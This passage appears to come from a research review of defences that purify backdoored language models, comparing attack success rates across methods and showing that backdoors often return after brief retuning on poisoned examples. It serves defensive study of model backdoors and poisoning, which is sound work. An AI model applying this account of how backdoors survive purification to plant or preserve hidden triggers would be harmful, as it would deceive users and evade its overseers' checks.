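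The table shows ASR averaged over five attacks. The rival in each row is the defence with the lowest average among those tested on the full model. The undefended figure in the last row is recalculated from the five individual results because the printed average, 84.75%, doesn't match them.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Best rival | Li and Kim, full model | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
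| 7B, negative or positive tone | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 13B, negative or positive tone | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 43.6% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13B, refusals | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The method clearly outperforms competing methods on refusals, where the backdoors were strong without a defence. The results for tone are less informative because two of the five attacks on the 7B model worked less than 5% of the time even when undefended.

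Li and Kim also give enough clean-model results to show that their purified models fail the definition. For one attack on the 7B model, the clean model never produced the attacker's refusal, while the purified adapter still did so 10.7% of the time. The 7B model purified in full also did worse than the clean model on ordinary tasks. It averaged 64.6% on eight multiple-choice tests (the paper prints 63.5%), compared with 66.3% for the clean model. The tone backdoor had cut its score on mathematical word problems from 23.0% to 13.6%, and full purification raised it only to 17.6%. The adapter version scored 20.9%.

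The tests give mixed support to the idea of a shared backdoor signature. Using six pairs instead of one cut the ASR for refusals from 40.9% to 10.7%, so variety helps. But a score based only on the size of the changes did just as well, with an ASR of 10.3%, while a score based only on agreement left it at 77.0%. Agreement mainly helped preserve performance on ordinary tasks.

In their main experiments, Li and Kim measure the ASR after fine-tuning on clean examples but don't retrain the purified models on triggered ones. A low ASR could therefore still mean that the backdoor was suppressed rather than removed.

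### Retraining purified language models

Fu and Gao provide the clearest retraining evidence for language models. They tested their own defences and several published ones on a poisoned adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, then retuned each purified model on five poisoned examples. The table shows the loss on those five examples during the first epoch. A low loss means the model relearned the backdoor easily.

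| Defence | ASR before retuning | ASR after one epoch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one trigger direction | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Dual-end projection, first version | 0% | 97.2% | 0.69 |
| Dual-end projection, second version | 0% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| NEEDLE | 58.3% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 2.27 |

Fu and Gao attribute dual-end projection to Li and Kim, but it is a separate method from the one that compares synthetic variants. Dual-end projection removes the main directions of the adapter's changes on both the input and output sides. On average, this left 55% of the energy of those changes.

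NEEDLE, from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), removes the trigger's direction except for the part that overlaps with a direction the model uses for ordinary prompts. In this adapter, the overlap was about 55%, so NEEDLE left much of the trigger's effect in place. The adapter has only eight directions per layer for both tasks, while a full model's weights have far more, so this result may understate how well NEEDLE defends full models.

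The backdoor also returned for every type of trigger that Fu and Gao tried. Removing one direction cut the ASR to zero for business phrases and paired ideas, but left it at 54.2% for double negation. After one epoch of retuning, the ASR was 100% for all types. Their strongest defence, which adds directions from a harmless adapter, kept the ASR at zero for all types after one epoch, but after two epochs it ranged from 25% to 100%. The comparison doesn't include a clean model's ASR for each trigger, so we can't tell how much of the return is due to what remained of the backdoor.

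In another test, the backdoor made the model write a phishing message in Chinese instead of a malicious command. One epoch of retuning raised the ASR to 100% in the purified model and 25% in the clean one. Backdoors also returned within one epoch in purified models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. These models are much smaller than the ones Li and Kim purified, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the larger models.

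### Which conditions researchers can test now

A researcher who plants a backdoor through fine-tuning or an adapter can test both conditions directly. She trains a clean twin, samples responses from it and the purified model on ordinary and triggered prompts, and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to those responses. A second clean twin, trained with a different random seed, would show how much difference to expect by chance. None of this is technically difficult, but Bouger and colleagues, Li and Kim, and Fu and Gao rely mainly on the ASR and general measures of performance.

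An even simpler test of the first condition is to apply the defence to a model that never had a backdoor, which should not change at all. Fu and Gao tried this on a harmless adapter that had taught the model to give answers of about 56 characters. After purification, the answers averaged 119 characters, much closer to the base model's 141. Their method had removed ordinary learning because it could not distinguish it from a backdoor. *Plato's Form* runs the same kind of check and reports that its defence is stable on clean models.

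If the backdoor comes from pretraining, as in Gaperon, making a true clean twin would require pretraining the model again without the poisoned text. Without one, researchers can still measure the ASR and retune the model, but a control from another model family would differ in many ways besides the backdoor.

Someone who downloads a suspicious model still can't test either condition. If the download is an adapter and she trusts the base model, her one safe option is to delete the adapter and return to the base model. Fu and Gao confirmed that this removes the backdoor completely, but it also removes everything useful the adapter had learned.
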